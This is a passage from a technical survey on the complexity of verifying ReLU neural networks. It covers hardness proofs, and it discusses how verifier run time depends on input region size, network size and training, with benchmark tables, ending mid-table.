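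The inputs can also take values in between, and these cause trouble. Take three variables and all eight clauses that one can form by negating some of them or none. Every assignment makes exactly one of the eight clauses false, so no assignment satisfies the formula. But at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) every literal equals 0.5, the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5, and all eight clauses output 1. The encoding has to exclude such inputs, and it does so with two more ReLUs per variable:

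bool(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

Here ε is a small positive constant. The output equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring every bool output to equal ε restricts each input to true or false. The encoding in the 2017 paper had a flaw at this step. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange give a different repair.

### One hidden layer, one output and any region

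Sälzer and Lange report that the verification problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

Verification can also be hard when the input region is simple. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) consider networks with one hidden layer and one output. They prove that deciding whether such a network's output stays at or below a given threshold is coNP-hard on any fixed region that contains a ball, however small.

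Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole numbers as weights. The question is whether one can divide the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem, Positive Cut, is NP-complete. The network has one input per node and two ReLUs per edge:

φ(x) = sum over all edges {i, j} of w_ij · [ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi)]

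The bracket equals |xi − xj|. If the nodes in one group have the value 1 and the others 0, each edge between the groups contributes its weight and every other edge contributes nothing. For example, in a graph with nodes A, B and C and weights of 2 on AB, −1 on BC and −3 on AC, separating B from the others gives 2 − 1 = 1. A positive cut therefore exists, and the network outputs 1 at the input (0, 1, 0). The other two divisions give −1 and −4.

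This time, the argument also holds for intermediate input values. Once the nodes are sorted by input value, each gap between neighbouring values defines a cut that separates the nodes above it from the nodes below. The output is the sum of the values of these cuts, each multiplied by the width of its gap, so it can be positive only if at least one cut has a positive value.

The network has no biases, so halving all the inputs halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding biases to the first layer can shift the origin to any point in the chosen region, so verifying a box of radius 0.001 is as hard as verifying the whole input space. Froese and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not the region. Every ReLU in this construction switches state exactly at the centre of the box, so shrinking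 the box never makes any of them stable. A network trained on data is unlikely to have all its ReLUs switch at the input a user wants to check.

### The role of the input dimension

Both constructions need many inputs, one for each variable or node. With few inputs, most combinations of ReLU states cannot occur, so counting the linear regions gives a much tighter worst-case bound than 2^n.

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches state along a hyperplane, which for two inputs is a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first in at most one point, so it passes through at most two regions and splits each of them. In general, line number k adds at most k regions. Fifty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions. For n ReLUs and d inputs, the maximum is

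C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. A verifier could simply visit every region and solve one linear program in each. The table gives the counts for 50 ReLUs and, as an illustration, the total time if each region took a millisecond.

| Inputs (d) | Linear regions, at most | Time at 1 ms per region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.3 seconds |
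| 5 | 2,369,936 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 13,432,735,556 | 155 days |
| 50 | 2^50, about 1.1 quadrillion | about 36,000 years |

Further layers multiply the count. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse networks with ℓ layers and at most n ReLUs in each hidden layer. They include the output layer in ℓ, so one hidden layer means ℓ = 2. Within each region left by the first hidden layer, the ReLUs of the second are again switched by hyperplanes, which can cut the region into as many pieces as before, and so on through the network. Enumerating all the regions and solving a linear program in each takes about

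n^((ℓ−1)d)

steps, times a polynomial in N. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so they have at most 2,369,936^6 linear regions, or about 10^38. That is far below the 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of states that one could write down, but still hopeless to enumerate.

It would help greatly if the exponent on the network's size did not depend on d, the number of inputs. This is possible for some problems. In a 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. It takes (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial whose degree does not depend on d. For five inputs, the first factor is 7,776 however many ReLUs the layer has.

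Froese and colleagues show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify all networks with one hidden layer and d inputs in time ρ(d) · N^o(d), where ρ can be any function and o(d) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than d. The exponent therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs. The hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n, which rules out even a running time like 2^√n.

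The proof has to encode a hard problem in very few inputs. The problem is to choose one node of each colour from a graph whose nodes have k colours, so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. Under the hypothesis, the time this takes must have an exponent proportional to k. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input indicates which node of that colour to choose.

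Each node receives a whole number from a Sidon set, a set such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 in which all sums of two members are different. In a small example, the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes are 4 and 8, and the only edge between them joins 1 and 8. Three ReLUs can make a narrow spike of height 1 around any chosen value. The network adds together spikes at 1 and 2 in the red input, spikes at 4 and 8 in the blue input, and a spike where the two inputs sum to 9. Because no other pair sums to 9, this last spike identifies the edge. At (1, 8) three spikes overlap, so the output is 3. At (2, 4) the output is 2 because there is no spike where the inputs sum to 6.

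In general, the highest output is k plus the number of pairs of colours if the required nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they do not. Verifying a property that separates these two cases therefore solves the graph problem. Each ReLU here needs only a few nonzero weights of moderate size, so verification would still be hard if networks were restricted to sparse, small weights.

The same paper shows that if the number of layers has no limit, finding a positive output is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. The first layers break the input number into digits, and each digit then serves as a separate input. Froese and colleagues also show that the exponent in the run time must depend on the number of inputs and the depth together in roughly the way that (ℓ−1)d does, so enumeration is essentially optimal in this sense.

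The qualifier "essentially" is needed because the theorem does not exclude an algorithm that takes n^(d/2) steps. The paper lists such savings as an open question. With 50 ReLUs and five inputs, that algorithm would reduce 312 million steps to about 18,000. A practitioner would notice the difference, even though a complexity theorist might call both running times exponential in d.

### Polynomial time in the number of neurons

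*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons for two kinds of network. The first kind has one hidden layer. The algorithm for these networks enumerates the regions between the hyperplanes. For n neurons and d inputs, its running time is proportional to n^(d+2)/d! multiplied by the time needed to solve a linear program.

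If d stays fixed, this is a polynomial in n. Ignoring the growth of the linear programs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 16 for two inputs and by 128 for five. For a colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, the factor would be 2^3074, which has 926 digits. The hardness proofs are consistent with the polynomial result because they apply to the case where d grows, since the 3-SAT encoding needs another input for every variable. Ferlez and Shoukry point this out themselves.

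The second kind is the two-level lattice network. It computes N affine functions of the input, takes the minimum over each of M chosen groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minimums. The pyramid g(x) = 1 − max(|x1|, |x2|) has this form, with just one group:

g(x) = min(1 − x1, 1 + x1, 1 − x2, 1 + x2)

The affine function that a lattice network outputs at a given input depends only on which function in each pair is larger there. The two functions in a pair are equal along a hyperplane, so about N²/2 hyperplanes divide the input space into regions where the whole network is affine. For fixed input dimension d, the number of regions is again polynomial in N, and the running times that Ferlez and Shoukry measured on lattice networks are consistent with polynomial growth.

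However, rewriting a deep network as a lattice does not always make it easy to verify. The number of different affine functions in a deep network can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, and the lattice must contain all of them, so the rewritten network could be exponentially larger than the original. The polynomial guarantee also cannot extend to networks of arbitrary depth, because verifying those is NP-hard even with one input.

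### Does the hardness depend on exact weights?

The networks in these proofs have simple weights, such as 1, −1 or 16, chosen by hand so that values cancel exactly. Training does not produce such weights. Perhaps the hard cases depend on this exact cancellation and would disappear if every weight changed slightly.

The simplex method is a precedent for this hope. It takes exponential time on some carefully built linear programs, yet works well in practice. Spielman and Teng explained why with smoothed analysis, which averages the running time over small random changes to the numbers in an instance chosen by an adversary. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial whichever instance the adversary chooses.

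*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies the same test to verification. The adversary chooses a network, and every weight and bias independently receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy values are then rounded to a fine grid and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and output threshold do not change.

The theorem applies when σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, and the original weights lie between −1 and 1. If NP is not contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected time for every network the adversary might choose. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most experts believe that NP is not contained in BPP, much as they believe P ≠ NP. One hidden layer is again enough for the result to hold, with at most three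 inputs to each ReLU.

The proof begins with a result by Johan Håstad about 3-SAT formulas. Suppose a formula is promised to have either an assignment that satisfies every clause or no assignment that leaves fewer than a tenth of the clauses false. Even with this promise, it is NP-hard to decide which is the case.

Soltanalian turns each clause into four ReLUs. Three of them compute ReLU(literal − 1/2) with an output weight of 2/3, so each true literal adds 1/3. The fourth subtracts the excess when more than one literal is true, so a clause contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so allowing values in between doesn't raise the maximum. For the eight clauses above, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) now gives −4/3, while every true-or-false assignment gives 7/3.

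With m clauses, the highest output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.9 · m/3 if it belongs to the other group. The property requires the output to stay at or below a threshold halfway between these two values. For 960 clauses, the values are 320 and 288 and the threshold is 304, so the noise would have to shift the output by at least 16 to change the verdict. Soltanalian adds up the largest effects that noise in each weight and bias could have on the output, as if they all pushed in the same direction. This total averages less than 9 for 960 clauses.

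The gap and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, so the gap remains larger. The random total also stays close to its average, and the chance that noise changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem with a small chance of error, and NP would be contained in BPP.

A hardness proof holds under constant noise only if its gap grows with the size of the network. Soltanalian tested this numerically on networks built from up to 128 copies of a small block, measuring the highest noise level at which the right verdict was still guaranteed in half of the trials. When the gap grew with the number of copies, this level stayed near 0.0011. When only one copy produced the gap, the level fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as copies were added. Many older hardness proofs have a fixed gap, so they would not hold under constant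 noise.

This July 2026 technical report has not been peer reviewed, and Soltanalian discloses substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. The clause construction is easy to check by hand and the rest combines standard tools, which makes a serious error less likely but does not replace a review. Even if the theorem is correct, the adversary still chooses the base network, and noise of 0.0005 leaves most of its design intact. The result shows that exact coincidences alone do not cause the hardness, but it gives no reason to think that a trained network resembles an encoded formula.

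### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

These results all describe the worst case over some family of networks. Any algorithm must take very long on some instances, but those instances could be rare, and nobody has shown that training tends to produce them. Froese and colleagues note that a guarantee of fast verification would need assumptions that keep the linear regions few and easy to enumerate. They do not know which assumptions would be natural, or whether networks trained on real data would satisfy them.

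The theorems also describe how run time must increase as networks get larger, but they set no minimum for any particular network. The proofs build a new network for every formula or graph, whereas a user may keep one network and move the input region from image to image. The hardness results don't show how much the run time will vary in that case.

One of the positive results does apply to a single region. Sälzer and Lange observe that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Only unstable ReLUs count, so a region with ten unstable ReLUs requires at most 1,024 linear programs, however large the network is.

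## What happens to run time as the input region grows?

As the radius ε grows, with the network, the property and the centre of the box fixed, the limits l and u on each ReLU's input move apart. Some ReLUs that were stable over the smaller box become unstable, and the triangles of those already unstable get taller. The margin shrinks or stays the same, because it is a minimum over a larger set. The relaxed bound lies below the margin and usually falls faster, so it tends to reach zero while the property still holds. From that radius on, the verifier has to split, and a smaller margin requires more accurate bounds before a branch can close.

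The task changes when the first counterexample enters the box, because an attack may then end the run before the search begins.

### The small network at every radius

The network g(x) = 1 + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) goes through all these stages. On the box of radius r around the origin, its margin is 1 − r and the bound at the root is 1 − 2r. Both ReLUs are unstable at every radius, but each triangle has height r, so the error grows with the box. (Around the point (0.65, 0), both ReLUs stay active until the radius passes 0.325 and the box crosses the diagonals.)

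| Radius r | Margin | Bound at the root | Course of the run | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0 | the first bound proves the property | 1 |
| from 0.5 up to 1 | from 0.5 down to 0 | 0 or lower | the search splits on both ReLUs | 7 |
| 1 or more | 0 or lower | −1 or lower | the attack finds a counterexample | 0 |

An attack that starts at (0.1, 0) and follows the steepest descent of g moves right until it reaches (1, 0), where g is zero. Without an attack, a search that follows one branch to its end would find a counterexample at its third node, since each of the four final cases now contains one.

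The work jumps at 0.5, stays level until 1, and then drops. It stays level only because this network has just two ReLUs to split. With thousands of ReLUs, the tree can keep growing as the radius approaches the threshold, the radius at which the property first fails.

### The hardest radius

This suggests that run time should be longest just below the threshold. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests this with boxes that stop a small distance δ short of a known point on the decision boundary, so the property holds by a small margin. α,β-CROWN proves many of the selected instances but begins to time out as δ shrinks, and NeuralSAT and PyRAT time out on more of them. The networks in this experiment are polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks is indirect.

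Other search problems behave similarly, and researchers call this the easy-hard-easy pattern. *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* illustrates it with a class of problems that are less likely to have a solution as the number of forbidden combinations rises. Half the problems have a solution at just over 75 forbidden combinations, and search difficulty peaks at about 85. Search is easier with few restrictions because solutions are plentiful, and with many because a program soon finds that none exists. In verification, the solutions are counterexamples, so a large box corresponds to few restrictions and a small box to many. The peak at 85 lies on the side where most problems have no solution, which corresponds to a radius just below the threshold.

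A radius just above the threshold can be hard too. Counterexamples then fill only a tiny part of the box, so an attack can easily miss them, and the search may close most of its branches before it reaches one that contains a counterexample.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, examined both sides of the threshold on three small classifiers of handwritten digits. They took ten images, left out any that a network misclassified, and varied ε from 0.001 to 0.4 in steps of 0.02. Near the threshold they moved inwards from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a run timed out. The cutoff was one hour. Each run passed an exact mixed-integer encoding to SYMPHONY, an open-source solver, so the method is complete in principle. (This assumes that the constants in the encoding are true upper limits. Where the software supplied none,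 the program used 100.)

Of 798 runs, 285 returned "holds", 36 returned "violated", 474 timed out, and three failed with an error. The timeout rate of 59% does not describe radii in general, because the design concentrates runs near the threshold. Bosman and colleagues saw the timeouts mainly where the verdict changes, as expected from the pattern. But most instances they expected to be violated also timed out, including some beyond the threshold.

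The likely reason, which the paper also gives, is that SYMPHONY does not run an attack. As a general-purpose solver, it has to find a counterexample during its search. Whether an instance is easy at a large radius therefore depends on the tool as well as the instance.

### Average times over many images

Measuring the effect of the radius requires a fixed network, but tables that list several radii sometimes cover different networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, report average times for a small classifier of colour photographs: 66 seconds at ε = 2/255 and 61 seconds at 8/255. Accuracy on unchanged photographs is 61% at 2/255 and 40% at 8/255, so these are two different networks.

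Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, verified the same networks at several radii. Their training method rewards ReLUs for keeping their state when the input changes slightly, and they compared it with three existing methods. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which is complete given enough time. They checked 1,000 images from each of two greyscale data sets, with a cutoff of 120 seconds, and 200 colour photographs, with a cutoff of 180 seconds. They seem to have counted each timeout as the full cutoff time when computing averages, because the average is exactly 120.0 or 180.0 seconds wherever every run that did not find a violation timed out.

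The smallest network tested on handwritten digits has about 4,800 ReLUs. After training with TRADES, a method that uses attacked images, about 28% of the ReLUs were unstable at ε = 0.1, 65% at 0.2 and 94% at 0.3. Across these three values of ε, the average run time rose from 3.6 to 13.7 to 81.1 seconds, and the share of images for which the verifier proved the property fell from 96.6% to 89.5% to 29.4%. With the new training method, only 52% of the ReLUs were unstable at ε = 0.3, and the average run time was 47.8 seconds.

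Verification can be slow even when most ReLUs are stable. The largest digit network has about 48,000 ReLUs, and under the new method more than half of them were stable at ε = 0.3. The remaining 23,000 or so were still too many for α,β-CROWN to prove the property for any image within the cutoff.

The colour photographs show how an average can rise and then fall. These are the results for a medium-sized network trained with Madry's method, which also uses attacked images:

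| Radius | Stable ReLUs | Proved to hold | Average time, all instances | Average time without violated instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 21.2 s | 27.5 s |
| 4/255 | 24.1% | 8.0% | 80.4 s | 156.5 s |
| 6/255 | 5.7% | 1.0% | 62.6 s | 175.0 s |
| 8/255 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 43.4 s | 179.6 s |

The average run time over all instances peaks at 4/255 and then falls because the verifier finds violations quickly. Without the violated instances, the average keeps rising towards the cutoff. At 8/255, the overall average of 43.4 seconds is possible only if at least three quarters of the instances are violated. Some of these may be photographs that the network mislabels even without any changes, since its accuracy is 69.5%.

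This curve shows the average run time across photographs, each of which has its own threshold. As the radius grows, more photographs pass their thresholds, so the average can rise and fall gradually even if the time for each photograph jumps. The true height of the peak is also unknown, because a run stopped by the 180-second cutoff might have needed 200 seconds or much longer.

The average run time sometimes only falls as the input region grows. For another network trained by Madry's method, on pictures of clothing, it fell from 19.3 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 10.4 at 0.3. Excluding violated instances, the average rose from 103.5 seconds to 120.0, the cutoff. The proofs had become harder, but few were left to attempt because at least 91% of the instances at 0.3 must have been violated.

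In a separate test on the same network, a standard 100-step attack failed to change the label of 31.7% of the images at ε = 0.3. α,β-CROWN left at most 9% of its instances without a counterexample and found counterexamples for the rest in about ten seconds or less on average. Unless the two sets of images differed greatly, the standard attack missed many violations that α,β-CROWN could find quickly.

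### More coordinates or more volume

The regions so far let every coordinate change and grew by radius. A region can also grow by letting more coordinates change. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for regions that contain every image differing from a given one in at most k pixels, where the changed pixels can take any value. Such a region is a union of boxes, one for each choice of k pixels. In a 28 by 28 image, there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels and 15.6 billion ways to choose four.

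With a cutoff of 1,800 seconds for most networks, FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the candidate instances at three pixels and 98.8% at four. It verified 87.8% of all instances with three to six pixels. Two networks were tested only at three pixels, one because it was by far the largest and the other because each of its pixels has three colour values. The results for more pixels therefore come from an easier set of networks, yet FocusBranch still verified a smaller share of instances.

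Volume is a third measure of size, but a poor guide to how difficult a region is to verify. The regions that FocusBranch verifies have zero volume in the space of 784 pixel values, just as a sheet of zero thickness has none in ordinary space. A box with radius ε and d inputs has volume (2ε)^d, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 32 when there are five inputs and by about 10^236 when there are 784. With 784 inputs, the volume doubles when the radius grows by less than 0.1%, a change that would usually make little difference to a verifier.

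Even with two inputs, one box can be harder to verify than another of equal area because of its shape. In the small network, if x1 ranges from −a to a and x2 from −b to b, the bound at the root is 1 − a − b. The square with a = b = 0.45 has a bound of 0.1, so the verifier needs one node. The rectangle with a = 0.9 and b = 0.225 has the same area and centre, but its bound is −0.125, so the verifier has to split.

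### Pairs of inputs

If a property concerns pairs of inputs, the region can also grow while the box of inputs stays the same. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) verifies that two nearby inputs anywhere in a large box always receive the same label. It considers only pairs that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, and only if the network labels both inputs with a confidence above τ. The set of pairs therefore grows when ε rises or τ falls.

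Their tool, TwoSafe, follows both inputs through the network together and computes limits on the difference between the outputs. If these limits are too loose, it splits the set of pairs. Athavale and colleagues prove that it is sound but do not claim that it is complete. They list timeouts and runs that exhausted the memory separately, without averaging them, and the cutoff was two hours. One of their networks recognises human activities from 561 sensor values and has 500 ReLUs:

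| Confidence τ | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | holds, 11.05 s | violated, 11.32 s |
| 0.7 | holds, 12.44 s | timeout |
| 0.8 | holds, 10.48 s | timeout |
| 0.9 | holds, 9.85 s | holds, 10.75 s |
| 0.99 | holds, 6.25 s | holds, 7.24 s |

At τ = 0.7, increasing ε tenfold raised the run time from 12 seconds to more than two hours. At τ = 0.99, the same increase added one second. In the right-hand column, the runs go from easy to hard and back to easy as τ falls and more pairs count. The timeouts lie between the settings where the property holds and the one where it is violated. TwoSafe proved every "holds" result in the table without splitting. For this network, when the first limits were not tight enough to prove the property, TwoSafe did not prove it within two hours.

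### Boxes inside boxes

If a property holds on a region, it holds on every part of that region. Boxes around the same input are nested, so each input has a single threshold radius, below which the property holds and above which it is violated. A user can locate this threshold among 200 candidate radii in at most eight runs by testing the middle candidate, discarding half of the candidates according to the result, and repeating. However, the runs get closer to the threshold, where each is likely to take longest, and if a run times out, the user cannot tell which half to discard.

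A verifier can also reuse work between nested regions. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search for the threshold that does this. The verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out, and each new run reuses the conflicts from earlier runs at larger radii. If the large box contains no counterexample with ReLUs 1 and 3 both inactive, the smaller box inside it cannot contain one either. A conflict from a small box may not hold in a larger one, so the verifier cannot reuse it there directly.

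The warmstarting method of Bosman and colleagues starts each run from the search tree and cuts of an earlier one, and it can do so whether the new radius is larger or smaller. In their encoding, a new radius changes only the limits on the inputs. The linear program at each final node gives a lower bound as a formula in those limits, so the solver can insert the new limits and immediately check which branches are still closed. For the small network, the formula at all four final nodes is 1 − r, so a tree built at r = 0.6 also proves the property at r = 0.9 without further splits.

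Bosman and colleagues paired radii at which the property held for the same image and network. Starting the run at one radius from the tree built at the other cut the average time from 538 to 16 seconds on the first network, from 730 to 83 on the second and from 503 to 21 on the third. These averages cover 1,780 pairs from only 285 instances, so the pairs are far from independent. Starting from the tree of a radius where the property held also settled 170 instances that had timed out before. Bosman and colleagues counted each of these timeouts as 3,600 seconds, so the true saving on them is larger than reported.

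When the property was violated at both radii, warmstarting raised the average time over 120 pairs from 142 to 731 seconds. Any counterexample in the smaller box is also in the larger one, so a second run on the larger box is unnecessary. SYMPHONY, which starts from a tree and a set of cuts, does not use this fact.

A smaller region can also take longer to verify than the larger one around it, even when the property holds on both. If the bounds come from linear programs, the splits that prove the property on the larger region also prove it on the smaller one, because the triangle relaxation of a ReLU over a narrower range lies inside the one over a wider range. But the verifier still has to find those splits, and on the smaller region its branching rule may rank the ReLUs differently and make a worse choice. With bound propagation, a tool that picks its slopes by a rule of thumb may even compute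 a looser bound on the smaller region than on the larger one.

Athavale and colleagues verified a particle classifier with 16 inputs, using a version of their property where only one of the two labels needs a confidence above τ. TwoSafe took 0.70 seconds at τ = 0.9 and 2.35 seconds at τ = 0.99. The second proof took more than three times as long, even though it covered only a subset of the pairs in the first. With runs this short, part of the difference may be due to chance.

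### Cutting a region into boxes

A user can also cut a hard region into smaller boxes and verify each one. If the property holds on every box, it holds on the whole region. A counterexample in any box disproves it, so the remaining boxes don't need checking. Each box has tighter limits, which should usually make its proof easier, but whether this saves time depends on how many boxes there are.

*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) reports that, once a region is large enough for the analyser to need extra refinement, run time grows roughly as exp(β · δ), where δ is the region's diameter and β is a constant. Covering a large region in smaller steps could therefore save time. The paper's method advances through the region in steps and tries to cover as much diameter per second as possible. Under the exponential formula, that speed is proportional to δ ·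 exp(−β · δ), which is highest at δ = 1/β. The analyser can answer "unknown", so the exponential growth may not carry over to complete verifiers.

Suppose a one-dimensional input region has a diameter of 10/β. Verifying it whole takes e^10, or about 22,000, units of time. Verifying it in ten equal slices takes e units per slice, or about 27 in total.

With d inputs, cutting each input's range into ten slices makes 10^d boxes. For five inputs, that is 100,000 boxes and about 272,000 units of time, twelve times as long as verifying the region whole. Cutting each range in half is still faster than verifying the region whole, since 32 boxes at e^5 units each take about 4,700 units. With eight inputs, halving gives 256 boxes and takes about 38,000 units, which is slower than verifying the region whole. For a digit image with 784 inputs, halving every range would produce about 10^236 boxes.

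Verifiers that split inputs avoid most of this growth because they split only the boxes where the bound is still too low. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits and 146 seconds at τ = 0.99, and 168,798 splits and 6,914 seconds at τ = 0.6, both with ε = 0.001. A total of 168,798 splits can divide a five-input region quite finely, but with 561 inputs it is too few to halve even 18 of the input ranges throughout the region.

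When a property concerns pairs of inputs, cutting the input box in two and checking only the pairs within each half misses any violating pair with one input on each side of the cut. TwoSafe therefore splits the set of pairs into slightly overlapping parts, so that every pair lies in at least one part.

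## What happens to run time as the network grows?

A larger network can take longer to verify because each bound requires arithmetic on more weights. Depending on the values of those weights, the network may also have more unstable ReLUs over the region, which loosens the bounds and gives the search more ReLUs to split.

### More arithmetic for each bound

In a network with L hidden layers of w ReLUs each, bound propagation bounds the output by passing one row of numbers back through about L matrices of w² weights each, which takes about L · w² multiplications. Before the search, the tool must also compute limits for every ReLU. Each ReLU requires its own row, which passes back through all the earlier layers, so the whole network takes about L² · w³ / 2 multiplications.

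Doubling the width therefore multiplies the set-up work by eight and the work for each later bound by four. Doubling the depth multiplies the set-up work by four and doubles the work for each later bound. A GPU does much of this work in parallel, so the measured time may grow more slowly until the GPU is fully used.

Two digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified show this effect almost in isolation. Both were trained the same way, but one has 4,804 ReLUs and the other 48,064. At ε = 0.1, the average time rose from 3.52 to 46.33 seconds, a factor of 13. For both networks, the solver explored at most one node on at least 99% of the images. Even if it had used its full 1,200 seconds on each remaining image, those images would account for at most 12 seconds of the larger network's 46-second average.

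### Five digit classifiers

The two networks are among five that Tjeng and colleagues compared at the same radius. Three of the five are convolutional, so each ReLU in their early layers depends on only a small patch of the image. All the figures are averages over the test images.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival labels ruled out, of 9 | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
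| Small convolutional | bound from a linear program | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 2 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional | attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional | bound from a linear program | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8 | 46.33 s |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | attacked images | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.69 s |
| One hidden layer of 500 | bound from a semidefinite program | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 4,641 | 312.43 s |

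The first two networks have the same architecture, yet one took 39 times as long to verify as the other. The slower network had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs, and its initial bounds ruled out fewer incorrect labels.

The slowest network is almost the smallest. It has one hidden layer, where interval arithmetic gives exact bounds, so nearly 300 of its 500 ReLUs actually switch state somewhere in the box around a typical image. The bounds at the output did not rule out any rival label. About 16% of its runs reached the cutoff, so its true average run time is higher than the measured one.

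Verifying the network with 400 ReLUs took ten times as many nodes as verifying the one with 48,064, but only a twelfth of the time, because its linear programs are much smaller. Ranking these two networks by node count alone would therefore put their run times in the wrong order, as ranking by ReLU count does for the others.

The number of unstable ReLUs predicts run time better, but still not reliably. The 500-ReLU network and the large convolutional network each have about 300 unstable ReLUs, yet their run times differ by a factor of almost seven.

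The run times of current tools also vary with the weights. In the competition results from Ladner and colleagues, the first 45 ACAS Xu instances check one property over one input box on all 45 networks, which share one architecture. The property holds for all of them. nnenum took between 1.0 and 77.5 seconds, while PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds, so a network that is slow to verify with one tool may be fast to verify with another.

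### How training changes the number of unstable ReLUs

Ordinary training adjusts a network to label its training images correctly. Two of the methods in the table also reduce an upper bound on the network's error over the whole box around each image. They compute this bound from a relaxation, which is tight only if the ReLUs add little approximation error, so training can reduce the bound by making ReLUs stable. Training on attacked images reduces the error at particular points in the box and makes ReLUs stable at most as a side effect.

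The method based on linear programs fits the network closely to the radius used in training. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs at other radii in the small convolutional network trained with this method for ε = 0.1. The count jumped as soon as the radius passed 0.102. Two networks trained in other ways showed no such jump. Verification time at the training radius may therefore be a poor guide to the time at a slightly larger radius.

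Training can also keep verification fast over much larger boxes, at the expense of accuracy. The same small architecture, trained separately for each radius, gave these averages:

| Radius | Unstable ReLUs | Always active | Always inactive | Time | Wrong labels on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1,553 | 3,130 | 3.52 s | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 3,203 | 1,486 | 7.32 s | 4.2% |
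| 0.3 | 151 | 3,991 | 662 | 5.13 s | 11.4% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 4,353 | 279 | 5.07 s | 26.1% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the box widens fourfold in every dimension, but the run time stays within a factor of about two. At ε = 0.4, more than 96% of the ReLUs keep one state over a typical box, so the network is nearly affine there. This makes its output easy to bound, but the network also mislabels a quarter of the digits.

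Large networks of similar size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Liu and colleagues' largest digit network had about 23,000 unstable ReLUs at ε = 0.3, and α,β-CROWN proved nothing about it within a two-minute cutoff. Tjeng and colleagues' network was almost the same size but, having been trained with the linear-program bound, averaged only 576 unstable ReLUs at the same radius. Their older verifier, running on eight processor cores, settled all but 0.07% of the images in an average of 99 seconds. The two studies used different cutoffs, but that probably explains little of the difference in results.

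Changing the weights after training can also shorten run time. In the slow 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues kept all 500 ReLUs but set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the output layer's to zero. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%, while the share of wrong labels rose only slightly, from 4.18% to 4.22%.

They enlarged the remaining weights to keep the total size of each layer's weights the same, so the ranges of the ReLU inputs did not shrink much overall. The gain may instead come from smaller linear programs with fewer extreme coefficients, both of which Tjeng and colleagues had expected.

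### Wider image classifiers in 2026

Ladner and colleagues include newer evidence from Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of networks that are robust but hard to verify. He trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a wider version of it for each of three tasks. Two use small colour photographs with ten possible labels, and the third uses somewhat larger photographs with 200. α,β-CROWN was then run on 10,000 images for each network, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds.

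| Task and radius | Network | Right on unchanged images | Right and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 10 labels, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
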